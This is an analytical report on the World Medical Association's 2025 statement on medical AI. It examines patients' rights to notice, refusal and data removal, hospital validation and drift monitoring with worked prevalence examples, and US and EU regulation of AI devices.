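The 2025 statement gives patients the right to be told about AI's role in their care, to refuse it and to dispute its recommendations. The first two rights apply only "where possible" or "where feasible", and the WMA doesn't say who decides what is feasible. The right to dispute has no such qualifier, but patients can use it only if they know that AI was involved.

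If a hospital copied these rights into its own rules, patients could demand roughly this:

| Patient's right | Qualifier | What the patient could insist on |
|---|---|---|
| To know AI's role in their care | "Where possible" | Notice before planned care, since few excuses other than an emergency would hold |
| To know AI's limitations and potential for error | None | A plain account of known weaknesses |
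| To refuse AI and have a human-only assessment | "Where feasible" | A reason, if the hospital says no |
| To have AI's contribution explained | None | An answer that suits the patient's needs |
| To dispute a recommendation and seek redress | None | A hearing, though the WMA names no body, deadline or remedy |
| To request removal of their data from AI systems | "Where feasible and legally permissible" | A reply to the request |

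Oddly, the hospital must always tell patients that AI can be wrong, but must tell them that it is using AI only where possible.

### What do patients want to be told?

Most Americans want to know about nearly every use of AI in their healthcare. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 US adults from June 2026. About 80% wanted to know if AI analysed a scan, made a diagnosis or explained a lab result. The share was 72% for taking notes during an appointment and 56% for scheduling one. Only 16% said a provider had used AI in their care, while 37% said no and 46% weren't sure. Some of those who said no were probably mistaken, since 71% of nonfederal acute care hospitals in the US used predictive AI in 2024, according to Healthcare Dive.

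Many people also want to be able to refuse the use of AI. In a November 2025 survey described in the University of Michigan's *AI in Healthcare*, 54% of US adults wanted providers to ask permission each time they used AI for clinical purposes such as diagnosis. Another 32% wanted only to be told, and 14% wanted neither. For billing and scheduling, 45% wanted to be asked for permission. Few people would enjoy approving every AI-assisted bill, so these answers may reflect a general unease about AI more than a considered view of each task.

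In smaller studies that let people explain their views, some were content to leave the use of AI to the doctor. One patient in *Patients' and Physicians' Perceptions of AI Integration in Prostate Cancer Diagnosis* compared the doctor to a plumber, whose tools a customer doesn't ask about. Another wanted to know whether AI had influenced the doctor's opinion. In *Attitudes of people living with dementia and their carers*, some participants felt they didn't need to be told about AI because they trusted Britain's National Health Service to test its tools. The 21 members of patient councils in *Patient expectations for artificial intelligence transparency and agency* strongly agreed that all patients should be informed (4.48 out of 5), but were neutral on whether patients needed a way to opt out (3.33). They were nearly all white and mostly had degrees, so they aren't typical patients, but their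 answers show that someone can want to be told about AI without wanting the right to refuse it.

Doctors worry that disclosure will overwhelm patients and add paperwork. In *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence*, a bioinformatician asked whether a surgeon also needs permission to use a particular type of suture. The comparison is fair for software that sharpens an image but poor for software that suggests whether to operate, because patients come to a surgeon for that judgement.

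Another argument is that patients don't need to know about AI if a doctor checks its work. Five of the 18 radiologists in *From resistance to reliance* took this view, while ten thought patients should be informed and able to consent. California has written a version of the argument into law. Since January 2025, its Assembly Bill 3030 has required clinics to label messages written by generative AI about a patient's clinical information, and to explain how to reach a human. The label isn't required if a licensed provider has read and reviewed the message, so a clinic that followed the physician-in-the-loop rule would never have to use it.

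Under Texas's Senate Bill 1188, in force since September 2025, practitioners who use AI for diagnosis or to recommend treatment must tell their patients about it and review the records it creates, so a doctor's review doesn't replace notice. This is closer to what most people in the surveys want, and it omits the WMA's qualifier "where possible". Neither state's law gives patients a right to refuse AI.

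Telling patients that AI will be used needn't take much time. An appointment letter could explain that software will mark suspicious areas on the mammogram and a radiologist will also read it. A poster saying that the hospital "may use AI" would be quicker but would tell patients almost nothing.

### Can a patient say no?

A hospital's ability to let patients refuse AI depends partly on how many do. In the Swedish breast-screening trial, AI reduced radiologists' work from two readings per woman to about 1.1. If 200 of 10,000 women refused AI and had two human readings instead, radiologists would do 11,180 readings instead of 11,000, an increase of 1.6%. If 3,000 refused, they would do 13,700, an increase of about 25%. A hospital could easily accommodate 200 refusals, so it would have trouble arguing that allowing them wasn't feasible. It should also tell women who refuse that screening with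 AI found a larger share of cancers in the trial.

Other systems are much harder to avoid. A sepsis program reads the records of everyone on the ward, and some scanners use AI to construct the image. *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act* similarly argues that consent to AI in public services means nothing unless the government keeps an AI-free alternative running. The phrase "where feasible" therefore has a serious weakness, because a hospital can make refusal infeasible by scrapping the alternative. Before buying a system, a hospital that took the right to refuse seriously would ask how patients could opt out of it.

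One possible compromise is to offer patients a choice only while a system is new. A member of the public in *Radiology artificial intelligence for prioritized imaging and diagnosis of lung cancer* thought patients should probably have a choice while doctors were testing the AI, but not once it was proven. This would suit people who object to being test subjects, but not those who want a human to make the judgement however good the software is.

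The World Medical Association requires safeguards to keep data "anonymous and non-traceable" for patients who can't refuse AI because it is too deeply built into the system. These safeguards would reassure a patient who fears that a software company will learn about an illness. But they don't help a patient who objects to software deciding how urgent a scan is, because the software still makes that decision using the anonymous data.

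A hospital also can't treat someone using truly anonymous data. A sepsis alert, for example, has to lead the nurse to the right bed. The hospital can send the software a code in place of the patient's name and keep the key, so that the software company never learns who the patient is, but this deliberately keeps the data traceable. If nobody could trace the data, patients couldn't dispute a result, and the hospital couldn't find the people affected by a fault.

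The anonymity rule makes more sense for copies that a software company keeps to improve its product, but even there, removing names may not be enough. *Listening to Patients' Voices on the Use of AI in Health Care* found that about 65% of respondents were comfortable with AI using their health data with their consent, while 53% were uncomfortable with it using de-identified data without consent. People apparently care about being asked, even when their data is anonymous.

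### Is trust a form of consent?

The WMA allows "consent for governance" where it is impractical for patients to understand the technology fully. Patients then trust physicians, institutions and regulators to protect their rights, safety and welfare.

The idea was used earlier in biobanks, which store tissue and data for research. Donors can't consent to each future study because nobody has planned it yet. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* explains that donors instead agree to an outline of the research aims and give control to a governing group, which should include participants. Boers, van Delden and Bredenoord (2015) used the phrase in the title of their editorial, *Broad Consent Is Consent for Governance*, a decade before the WMA used it.

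There is a good case for having a hospital committee oversee AI tools instead of asking patients to consent to each one. A patient who stays for a week might encounter a dozen such tools, in the scanner, the laboratory, the pharmacy and the records. If each had its own form, most people would sign without reading. A committee that tests the tools and withdraws the bad ones protects those people better than their signatures do. Patients already rely on hospitals in this way for much else, such as sterilising surgical instruments.

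The objection is that this replaces consent with trust. To consent, people have to understand a choice well enough to make it and be able to say no. A donor who dislikes how a biobank is run can keep the sample and lose nothing, but a patient with a suspected stroke needs the scan. If that patient can't refuse the AI, the hospital is notifying them rather than asking for consent, and it would be more honest to say so.

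The WMA's condition for using the model is also too easy to meet, because hardly any patients, and few doctors, have a "full technical comprehension" of a neural network. Informed consent has never required such comprehension. Someone who agrees to a general anaesthetic needs to know the risks and the alternatives, not the pharmacology. Similarly, a patient could learn what AI software does, how often it is wrong, who checks it and what would happen without it.

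A milder reading is possible, because the WMA writes that informed consent may "extend to" governance. Patients would still get the information they can use, and governance would deal with the rest. Lensink, Boers, Jongsma, Bredenoord and colleagues (2022) recommend a similar combination for biobanks in *Better governance starts with better words*. Consent can show that someone gave a sample knowingly and voluntarily, but it can't ensure that the biobank respects that person's interests for the next 20 years, so they want donors to have a continuing say. They also argue that people's high trust in research makes it more important to protect their interests.

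The WMA requires the patient's trust to be "justified" but gives patients no role in checking whether it is. The statement's governance provisions mention physicians, hospital leaders, technology teams, ethics committees and outside auditors. The current version of the WMA's Declaration of Taipei, on health databases and biobanks, requires those who run them to consult the people whose data they hold and to publish relevant information (WMA, 2016). A hospital could apply the same idea to AI by giving patients seats on the committee that approves it and publishing a list of its tools with their error rates, which would give patients some evidence on which to base their trust.

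### Explanations, disputes and insurers

A useful explanation for a patient differs from a technical account of the model. If software ranks a patient as a low priority for a scan, the patient needs to know which facts affected the ranking, so that they can point out any that are wrong.

European law already requires something like this, but only for some decisions. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, a person can get meaningful information about the logic of a fully automated decision that has legal or similarly serious effects. In most such cases, they can also contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that the person must be able to understand how their data affected the result, so providing only a formula isn't enough.

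These rights generally don't apply if a human makes the decision with AI's help. A doctor's review can therefore remove a patient's legal right to an explanation, much as it removes the label in California. But a hospital can't rely on a token signature, because the Court held in 2023 that a credit score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The WMA's statement is broader than the EU regulation here, since patients may ask for an explanation and dispute a recommendation whether or not a doctor has reviewed it.

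The WMA's right to dispute also covers insurers' use of AI to decide on care, payment and coverage. Doctors resent these decisions whether AI or people make them. In his Porto speech, which the WMA printed in its journal, Ashok Philip complained about "medically illiterate people" who question treatments and delay care. He wanted insurers and state bodies to have a suitably qualified doctor consult the treating doctor before they refuse a treatment that doesn't fit their guidelines.

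A right to dispute an insurer's decision helps patients only after a refusal, and only if they use it. An insurer may refuse a scan as medically unnecessary without mentioning software, and the WMA doesn't expressly require insurers to disclose their use of AI. If an insurer wrongly refuses 1,000 scans and 50 patients appeal and win, the other 950 patients still don't get their scans.

California's Senate Bill 1120, also in force since January 2025, applies at an earlier stage. Under this law, AI may not deny, delay or modify care on grounds of medical necessity. A physician or another licensed professional competent in the clinical issues must make that decision, and the software may not rely solely on data about groups. This could help all 1,000 patients if the reviewers examine the cases properly. But state insurance law generally doesn't cover health plans that American employers fund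 themselves, so many workers don't benefit.

Some errors are almost impossible for one patient to discover. HIFA's *The second streamed session of the workshop to revise the WMA's Declaration* (2025) describes an algorithm from the American company Optum that estimated patients' health needs from how much had been spent on their care. Spending on black patients was lower for socioeconomic reasons, not because they were healthier. A black patient who checked the spending figures would have found them accurate. The bias appears only when someone compares groups of patients, so a right to dispute can't replace the bias audits that the WMA also wants.

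### Can a patient take their data back?

The WMA wants limits on the purposes for which anyone uses patients' data. *Artificial intelligence for good health* gives an example of what can happen without clear limits. The Royal Free hospital trust in London shared identifiable data on 1.6 million patients with Google DeepMind, an AI company, to improve the care of acute kidney injuries with an alert app. Critics asked whether testing the app required so much data and why DeepMind needed to keep it indefinitely. "Improving care" is too vague a purpose to settle either question, whereas "testing a kidney alert for 12 months" would at least set an end date.

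The WMA also wants transparency about where training data came from and how diverse and how good they are. A clinic in Nairobi could then find out, for example, that a skin-cancer program had been trained mostly on pictures of pale skin.

Deleting a patient's record doesn't remove its influence from a model already trained on it. For example, a very simple model might predict how long patients will stay in hospital by averaging 100 past stays. If those stays total 500 days, it predicts five days. Suppose one patient, who stayed for 25 days, asks the hospital to remove their data. The hospital deletes the record, but the model still predicts five days until somebody recalculates the average from the other 99 stays, which gives 475 ÷ 99, or about 4.8 days.

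Nobody can simply recalculate a neural network to leave out one patient's record. Training adjusts the network's millions or billions of numbers, called weights, a little after each batch of records, and each adjustment starts from the weights that the earlier ones produced. Subtracting the adjustment that came from one patient's record therefore doesn't produce the model that would have existed without that record.

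The surest way to remove a patient's record from a trained model is to train the model again without it, which can be very expensive. A developer can prepare for this by dividing the records among, say, 20 smaller models and combining their answers. Removing a record then means retraining only one of the 20, though the combined system may be less accurate. Quicker methods approximately undo the effect of a record, but it is difficult to prove that they have worked.

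This matters little for most people, because one ordinary record among a million barely changes a model. But models sometimes memorise unusual records, so a patient with a very rare disease has more reason to worry.

The AI statement doesn't distinguish between deleting a record and retraining a model. The Declaration of Taipei is clearer about the limits. People can withdraw identifiable data from a health database at any time, but only from future use, and they can't withdraw data that have been made non-identifiable. Under the anonymity rule, a patient who can't refuse AI gets anonymity instead, and may unfortunately then lose the chance to have the data removed. The Declaration also requires databases to keep data traceable in line with the consent people gave, which is hard to reconcile with making data "non-traceable".

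### Do doctors get better protection than patients?

The WMA's rules on data about clinicians, such as their keystrokes, are more detailed than its rules on patients' data:

| | Clinicians | Patients |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | In advance, about what data the hospital collects, how it will analyse them and who will have access | About AI's role in their care "where possible", and about how their data contribute to it |
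| Consent | Explicit consent for uses beyond direct patient care or feedback they asked for | Consent, which may extend to trust in governance |
| Use against them | No penalties or unrealistic quotas | A general protection against misuse, and a right to dispute AI recommendations |
| Secondary use, such as commercial analytics | Separate ethical review and consent | The same safeguards as clinicians, by cross-reference |

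When software records a consultation to draft the notes, the recording contains both the doctor's voice and the patient's. The WMA says the doctor must know beforehand who will have access to it, but doesn't spell out the same duty to the patient, whose words are probably more sensitive.

In the WMA's defence, it does require patients' data to have "the same ethical safeguards" as clinicians' data, as well as those in the Declaration of Taipei. Taken literally, this requires a hospital to get a patient's explicit consent before letting a company train a commercial model on their records. That is much stronger than consent for governance, and the WMA doesn't say which rule takes priority. A patient who objects to such training should quote the rules on data rather than those on consent.

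There are good reasons to stop hospitals from penalising doctors with this data, but the WMA's ban is too broad. Keystroke counts can make a careful doctor look slow, and doctors who know that the hospital is watching may hesitate to override the AI. But if a hospital's logs showed a doctor approving 300 AI-written reports at five seconds each, the hospital could not repurpose the logs to penalise the doctor. Using them for administrative oversight would require separate ethical review and consent. The doctor could refuse consent, although the patients have a strong interest in knowing whether the doctor checked their reports. An exception for serious risks to patients, with an independent body controlling access to the logs, would protect both doctors and patients better.

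No equivalent ban protects patients. An insurer may use a patient's records to refuse payment, and the patient can only dispute the decision afterwards.

### The revision of the Declaration of Taipei

The WMA may settle some of these questions by revising the Declaration of Taipei, which it adopted in 2002 and last updated in 2016. It set up a workgroup for the revision in April 2025. The WMA (2026) explains in its spring 2026 activity report that AI and other advances are breaking down the distinctions between clinical care, research and public health. The current Declaration covers identifiable data only "beyond the individual care of patients", but a hospital can use the same scan to treat a patient and to train a model. The AI statement already applies the Declaration to all patient-identifiable information that AI systems use or generate.

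The WMA has consulted experts at a series of open meetings:

- Taipei, December 2025. According to HIFA, participants discussed a new Taiwanese law that lets people opt out of non-medical uses of their national health insurance records. They also discussed "dynamic consent", in which researchers keep donors informed of new plans through a phone or another device and donors can reply. This would give people a continuing say, but it would be difficult and expensive.
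- São Paulo, March 2026. The subject was who wants to use health data and for what. The chair of the World Patients Alliance gave a keynote address, as the World Patients Alliance (2026) reported.
- Vatican City, June 2026. The meeting dealt with fairness, including the shortage of data on marginalised groups and how to share the benefits of research, according to the WMA's *Advancing Equity and Ethical Governance in Health Data and Biobanks* (2026).
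- Oslo, September 2026. The programme from the WMA (2026) set consent against the common good and trust in public authorities. Speakers from the Nordic countries, which make extensive use of health registries, were to discuss which safeguards can work beyond consent.

The Oslo meeting came closest to addressing the dispute over whether governance can replace individual consent. If the new Declaration accepts strong oversight instead of individual consent for registries, hospitals will find it easier to defend doing the same for AI.

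The revision isn't finished, and the 2016 text still applies. The WMA has listed a fifth expert meeting. The General Assembly met in Rotterdam in October 2026, a few weeks after the Oslo meeting. The next Assembly, which could adopt a new text, is due in Bangkok in October 2027, according to the WMA's *Current Events*. The AI statement refers to the Declaration without giving a year, so a new version would presumably change what the WMA expects of hospitals' AI systems even if the statement isn't amended.

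## What testing and monitoring does the statement ask for?

The WMA wants AI tools tested before clinicians rely on them and checked for as long as they remain in use. The 2025 statement covers every stage from design to audit, but it sets no pass mark and often doesn't specify who should do the work. Many US hospitals do less than the WMA asks, and so do the developers of most AI devices, judging by the evidence they have published.

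### From design to audit

Suppose a hospital wants software that warns staff when a patient may be developing sepsis. Under the World Medical Association's statement, the tool would go through these stages:

| Stage | What the WMA asks for | Who has to act | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design | Practising physicians take part from the outset | Developers and physicians | How many physicians, and from which fields |
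| Ethical and equity assessment | A check before clinical use, adapted to the local setting and patients | Not stated | What finding would stop the tool |
| Validation | Real-world proof of consistent performance, clinical efficacy and usability | Not stated | How good the results must be |
| Fit with clinical work | A tool that supports existing routines and doesn't disrupt them | Clinical, management and technology teams | Who decides if they disagree |
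| Logging | A way to track AI recommendations against final decisions | Not stated | Who reads the log, and how long to keep it |
| Monitoring | Continuous checks for performance drift | Healthcare facilities | How often to check, and how large a drop matters |
| Incident reporting | Freedom to report incidents and question outcomes | Physicians | Who receives a report and must respond |
| Audit | Regular reviews, including bias audits | Not stated | Who audits, and how often |

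The third column has gaps because of how the WMA phrased its demands. For example, it writes that AI systems "must also undergo" equity assessments but doesn't specify who must carry them out, so a developer and a hospital could each assume that the other is responsible. A sensible division would have the developer show that the tool works in general and the hospital check that it works on its own patients, since only the hospital has their records.

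An equity assessment of the sepsis tool might start with its inputs. Finger-clip oxygen sensors tend to read too high in people with dark skin. If the tool relies on those readings, it may miss sepsis more often in these patients, and the hospital would want to know that before anyone uses the tool.

The WMA wants the equity assessment before clinical deployment, but real-world validation only before "widespread adoption". This makes sense because real-world validation requires using the tool in a clinic. A hospital can start by running the software silently for a few months, keeping its predictions about current patients hidden from ward staff and later comparing them with what happened. This measures accuracy without risk to patients, but doesn't show how clinicians will respond to the predictions. At the Nairobi clinics, the AI tool improved clinicians' decisions without a clear improvement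 in patients' health, so accuracy alone doesn't establish the "clinical efficacy" that the WMA wants.

The statement says physicians must be "empowered" to report incidents, but doesn't mention nurses or pharmacists, who may be the first to notice a problem. It also doesn't require the hospital to tell the developer, or other hospitals with the same software, about an incident. AI incidents are hard to recognise, since a cancer that software missed looks like any other missed cancer until someone compares many cases.

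Read literally, the "Continuous audit" provision calls for audits of "regulatory processes and bodies", not the AI tools themselves. The WMA mentions external audits elsewhere, but those are for checking whether a hospital protects its data. So no provision clearly requires an outsider to check that a tool still works. The WMA probably meant to require such checks, because it is hard to see how anyone could audit for bias without examining the tools.

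### Why should a hospital test a tool itself?

Even if a developer reports a tool's accuracy honestly, the tool may be much less useful in another hospital. Sensitivity is the share of ill patients that a tool flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients that it clears. Suppose a tool has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%. A specialist clinic where 10% of patients have the disease uses it, and so does a general practice where 1% have it. Each tests 10,000 patients:

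| | Specialist clinic (10% ill) | General practice (1% ill) |
|---|---|---|
| Ill patients flagged | 900 of 1,000 | 90 of 100 |
| Healthy patients flagged | 450 of 9,000 | 495 of 9,900 |
| Share of positive results that are correct | 900 ÷ 1,350 = 67% | 90 ÷ 585 = 15% |

In general, if *p* is the share of patients who have the disease (its prevalence):

share of positives that are correct = (sensitivity × *p*) ÷ (sensitivity × *p* + (1 − specificity) × (1 − *p*))

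The software is equally accurate in both places, but the general practice has far fewer ill patients and a slightly larger number of healthy ones who could be flagged by mistake. Its doctors would have to reject about five in six alerts, and might start to do so out of habit. Negative results are more reliable there, though, with about one in 940 wrong, compared with one in 87 at the specialist clinic.

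The practice could ask the developer to raise the tool's alert threshold. If that changed its sensitivity to 80% and its specificity to 99%, the practice would get 179 alerts instead of 585, and 45% of the 179 would be correct. But the tool would miss 20 ill patients instead of 10. Whether the change is worthwhile depends on the disease and on what happens to people after a false alarm, which is a reason to involve local doctors in the decision.

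Hospitals have widely adopted AI tools without finding out how well they worked. More than half of US hospitals deployed the Epic Sepsis Model, which missed 67% of patients with sepsis and produced alerts for 18% of all hospitalised patients, according to *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes* (Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues, 2026). A hospital could have checked for these problems by running the model on its own past records.

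### Has the software changed, or have the patients?

Performance drift is a different problem from low prevalence, because the tool's sensitivity or specificity itself changes after deployment. The WMA warns that this can happen when a tool meets new kinds of patients, when clinical practice changes, or even in the same population over time. A hospital that monitors the wrong number can easily confuse the two. Here is what might happen at the specialist clinic, again for 10,000 patients:

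| | Share of positives that are correct | Ill patients missed |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 67% | 100 |
| Prevalence falls to 5%; the tool is as accurate as before | 49% | 50 |
| Sensitivity drifts down to 70%; prevalence is still 10% | 61% | 300 |

The drift is much more dangerous than the fall in prevalence because it triples the number of missed patients. But if the clinic tracks only how many alerts are correct, the drift looks minor next to an alarming fall in prevalence. A log of alerts and doctors' responses can't reveal the missed patients by itself, so the clinic also has to follow up some of the patients the software cleared.

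In practice, though, prevalence and sensitivity may both fall when a tool moves from a specialist clinic to a general practice, because patients at the specialist clinic often have more advanced disease, which is easier to detect.

Small hospitals and practices also see too few cases to measure the tool's sensitivity reliably. If a general practice tests the tool on 1,000 patients, only about ten of them will have the disease. Even if the tool's sensitivity there is 70%, it has about a 15% chance of finding at least nine of the ten, which would appear to confirm the promised 90%. Such a practice needs to pool its results with others, but the WMA doesn't suggest who might organise that. The WMA also wants AI to reach places with few resources, where proper testing is hardest.

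### How many hospitals test their AI?

Most US hospitals that use predictive AI say they test it, but a large minority don't. *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* reports that the share of these hospitals that had evaluated all or most of their models for accuracy rose from 62.6% in 2023 to 70.7% in 2024. The share that had done so for bias rose from 45% to 56.9%. In 2024, 58.1% evaluated and monitored models after putting them into use.

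Hospitals reported these figures themselves. According to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, the national survey asks whether a hospital has evaluated its predictive AI using data from its own hospital or health system. That is the right question, but a hospital could answer yes after either a quick look at 50 old records or a six-month study.

The question also leaves out generative AI, which has spread fastest. Richwine, Everson and Nong found in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (2026) that 77% of hospitals used it in 2025, up from 32% a year earlier. The most common use was drafting notes from recorded consultations, at 73% of hospitals. These drafts are harder to test than a sepsis alert because many versions of a note can be acceptable and the worst error may be an omission.

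Testing also takes staff time. If a hospital spent ten minutes checking each of 200 records a month from patients a tool had cleared, the checks would take about 33 hours. Richwine and colleagues report that hospitals with any AI had an average of 9.4 different uses for it. Similar checks for nine uses would take 300 hours a month, or nearly two full-time jobs.

The WMA wants to protect physicians from this kind of burden. It treats their well-being as a matter of patient safety and wants transparency "without adding paperwork or extra administrative tasks". A hospital could automate the log and hire other staff to do much of the checking, but someone with clinical knowledge still has to judge the difficult cases. The most practical way to apply the WMA's principle is to estimate the time this work will take before buying a tool. If checking the tool takes more time than it saves, and patients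 do no better with it, the hospital shouldn't buy it.

The WMA also wants hospitals and developers to weigh environmental impact alongside clinical validation, but it doesn't suggest how to measure that impact. A hospital could ask developers how much electricity their tools use and, if two tools perform equally well, choose the one that uses less. It should also consider how a tool affects care, since one with many false alarms may lead to unnecessary scans, which use energy.

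### How good is the evidence behind AI devices?

A regulator's authorisation may not justify less testing by a hospital, because public trial evidence for authorised tools is scarce. Abulibdeh and colleagues looked for public evidence on all 1,357 AI devices that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised by 5 December 2025, and could link only 34 to registered trials. Only three of those trials mainly set out to measure outcomes that matter directly to patients, such as survival, serious illness or quality of life. Most of the others measured accuracy. Nine had fewer than 100 participants, and only nine reported results for any subgroup, such as women or older people.

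Three is very few, even though the count probably misses some trials. The researchers found registrations through links in the FDA's own summaries, which are unlikely to include a trial that a university started after the device came to market. Some devices also don't need a trial of patient outcomes. Software that measures the size of the heart on a scan, for example, can reasonably be judged on its accuracy. The Swedish breast-screening trial enrolled more than 100,000 women, and nobody could run a trial that large for each of 1,357 devices.

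Part of the explanation is how most devices reach the market. Under the FDA's 510(k) pathway, a developer has to show that a new device is "substantially equivalent" to an existing one, so weaknesses in the evidence for the older device can carry over to the newer one. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* examined 691 AI devices cleared between 1995 and 2023, of which 668 took this route. Developers reported a bias assessment for only 8.7% of the devices, and study participants' demographic characteristics for 4.5%. Some developers may have done more than they reported, but hospitals can't use unreported results to assess equity.

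*Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use* found studies of clinical performance for half of the devices it covered. For another quarter, the developer stated that no such studies had been done. Most of the studies used past data, and only 2% were randomised trials.

*Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* cites research in which devices authorised without clinical validation were 2.8 times more likely to be recalled. This doesn't prove that validation prevents recalls, because developers who validate their products may also be more careful in other ways. Abulibdeh and colleagues cite another analysis, in which 6% of 950 AI devices were recalled. Nearly half of the recalls came within a year of clearance, which is a good reason to monitor a new tool most closely in its first year.

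The problem also affects other countries, because they often treat FDA clearance as a sign that a device is ready to use. Of the 34 trials, 23 took place only in the United States. A hospital in Uganda that buys one of these devices may have different patients, scanners and rates of disease, so the local assessment that the WMA wants matters even more there.

### Is an explanation as good as proof?

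The World Medical Association generally wants an AI system to be more explainable when it poses a greater clinical risk or has more autonomy. Software that sorts referral letters would need little explanation, while a tool that recommends stopping a patient's heart medicine would need much more. If nobody can fully explain a system used in life-and-death decisions, the WMA asks for additional safeguards and oversight, but doesn't say what they should be. It worries that clinicians who can't question AI will either reject a valuable tool or rely too heavily on an opaque one.

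A common objection is that proven accuracy matters more than an explanation. Psychiatrists have prescribed lithium for bipolar disorder for decades because trials have shown that it helps, although researchers still don't fully understand how it works. Similarly, suppose one sepsis tool explains every alert and finds 70% of cases, while another explains nothing and finds 90%, with the same number of false alarms. Most patients would surely prefer the second. For every 100 people with sepsis, the first tool's explanations would have to help doctors find another 20 to make up the difference.

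But this comparison depends on the hospital knowing how accurate both tools are on its own patients. If it has never tested them, an explanation may be a doctor's only way to notice that something is wrong.

The evidence on whether explanations work this way is discouraging. In the experiments described earlier, citations helped persuade dermatology physicians of wrong answers, and visual explanations didn't protect clinicians from biased advice.

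Simpler information may be more useful. If the dosing software described earlier had shown "kidney result from last month" beside its recommendation, the doctor would have had a definite fact to check. Explanations can also help developers during testing. Suppose an image-analysis program marks the parts of a chest X-ray that influenced its result, and it keeps marking a metal label in the corner. The program may have learned to recognise the hospital that took the X-ray instead of the disease. A developer reviewing hundreds of images is much more likely to spot this than a doctor looking at one.

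The WMA's rule on explanations is more convincing for clinical risk than for autonomy. A doctor who reviews every output can read the explanation in time to catch a mistake. If the AI acts alone, an explanation can help people work out afterwards what went wrong, but it can't prevent the first mistake. Above all, a more autonomous system needs stronger proof that it works. The WMA requires validation for all AI systems, but doesn't say that the standard of proof should rise with autonomy.

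### What does US law require?

US law exempts some software from device regulation partly because clinicians can check its reasoning. In 2016 Congress decided that certain clinical decision support isn't a medical device, so it doesn't need the FDA's authorisation. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (January 2026) explains how the agency interprets the exemption.

Software must meet four conditions to qualify for the exemption. It can't analyse medical images or certain signals, according to the law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026), so AI that reads X-rays remains a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) explains that the software must also be intended to let health professionals independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they don't rely primarily on those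 recommendations. A program that reads a patient's written record and suggests an antibiotic, with references to guidelines, might therefore be exempt.

This assumes that doctors who can check the reasoning will catch the errors, but in experiments they often don't. A busy doctor may also have no time to open the references. The WMA asks for validation as well as explainability, which is safer.

In recent guidance, the FDA said it will ease enforcement of the device rules for certain software that recommends a single diagnosis or treatment, according to National Law Review's *Ringing in the New Year with Digital Health* (2026). The day after issuing the guidance, the agency withdrew a 2017 document on the clinical evaluation of medical software, as Sheppard Mullin's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026) reports. The FDA's commissioner said the aim was to "cut unnecessary regulation and promote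 innovation" in AI. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the agency made these changes without asking for public comment, which is unusual, and that the guidance doesn't specifically mention AI.

Covington notes that critics of the previous guidance, from 2022, argued that it added conditions that weren't in the law and held back useful software. But no regulator checks exempt software before a hospital buys it, so the hospital's own testing matters more. In 2024, almost three in ten of the US hospitals using predictive AI hadn't tested most of their models for accuracy.

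### What does EU law require?

The European Union plans to regulate medical AI more strictly, but has postponed the main rules. Its AI Act places extra duties on "high-risk" AI. An AI medical device is generally high-risk if a notified body (an independent organisation that certifies products) must assess it. This covers the vast majority of AI medical devices, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing's *Update AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk*.

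The duties resemble the WMA's list. Developers must manage risks, control the quality of their data, build in logging and human oversight, meet standards of accuracy and cybersecurity, and monitor their products after sale. Hospitals that use high-risk AI must keep its logs for at least six months and assign trained people to oversee it, though these people don't have to be physicians. Unlike the WMA's demands, these duties are assigned to specific parties, and authorities can enforce them with fines.

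For medical devices, these duties were due to start on 2 August 2027, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, has moved the date to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament voted for the change on 16 June (*Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*, 2026), and the amendments were in force by the end of July, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). One reason for the delay was that the technical standards and the system for assessing products weren't ready.

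Device manufacturers wanted to follow only the EU's existing medical device laws, which already regulate AI products. They argued that following the AI Act as well would duplicate work. The final text keeps both sets of rules, but the European Commission can limit the AI Act's duties where device law already contains equivalent ones. Team-NB's *Artificial intelligence Council Parliament agree to simplify and streamline rules*, a comment from an association of notified bodies, explains that a single procedure will check a product against both laws, which may also reduce the duplication.

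The manufacturers may still get much of what they want, because in December 2025 the Commission proposed a reform that would make device law the main framework for medical AI and apply the AI Act only to a limited extent, according to Taylor Wessing. The European Parliament's health committee has adopted its position on the reform, according to Pharmazeutische Zeitung's *EU plant einfachere Zulassung von Medizinprodukten*, and the full Parliament is due to vote in December 2026, as Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026) reports. The duties planned for 2028 could therefore change before they apply to medical devices. A hospital that wants logs, drift monitoring and prompt warnings about faults before then should write them into its contracts with developers.

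## Does the statement fit AI that treats people without a doctor?

The 2025 statement is a poor fit for AI that treats people without a doctor. The WMA wrote it mainly for doctors who use AI, so it gives little guidance on services in which no physician sees the case, and even less on people who consult a chatbot by themselves. Utah has started to test services without a physician for repeat prescriptions and acne. Most of its results so far come from a stage in which doctors still checked every prescription, so they are weak evidence of how safe the AI is without that check.

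### Who falls outside the scope clause?

The World Medical Association (WMA) statement applies to all uses of AI in medicine "where AI primarily augments human decision-making". Suppose a company's app renews prescriptions for blood pressure pills. While a doctor approves each renewal, the app augments the doctor's decision and the statement applies. If the company stops requiring that approval, the app makes the decision itself and seems to fall outside the clause. Removing the doctor would then free the company from the WMA's demands for testing and monitoring.

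The word "primarily" is also hard to apply because the WMA doesn't say whether to judge a single decision, a product or a whole service. An app that handles 72 of every 100 requests alone and passes the other 28 to a doctor makes most of the decisions itself, but its developer could argue that it augments the doctors' work by leaving them only the difficult cases.

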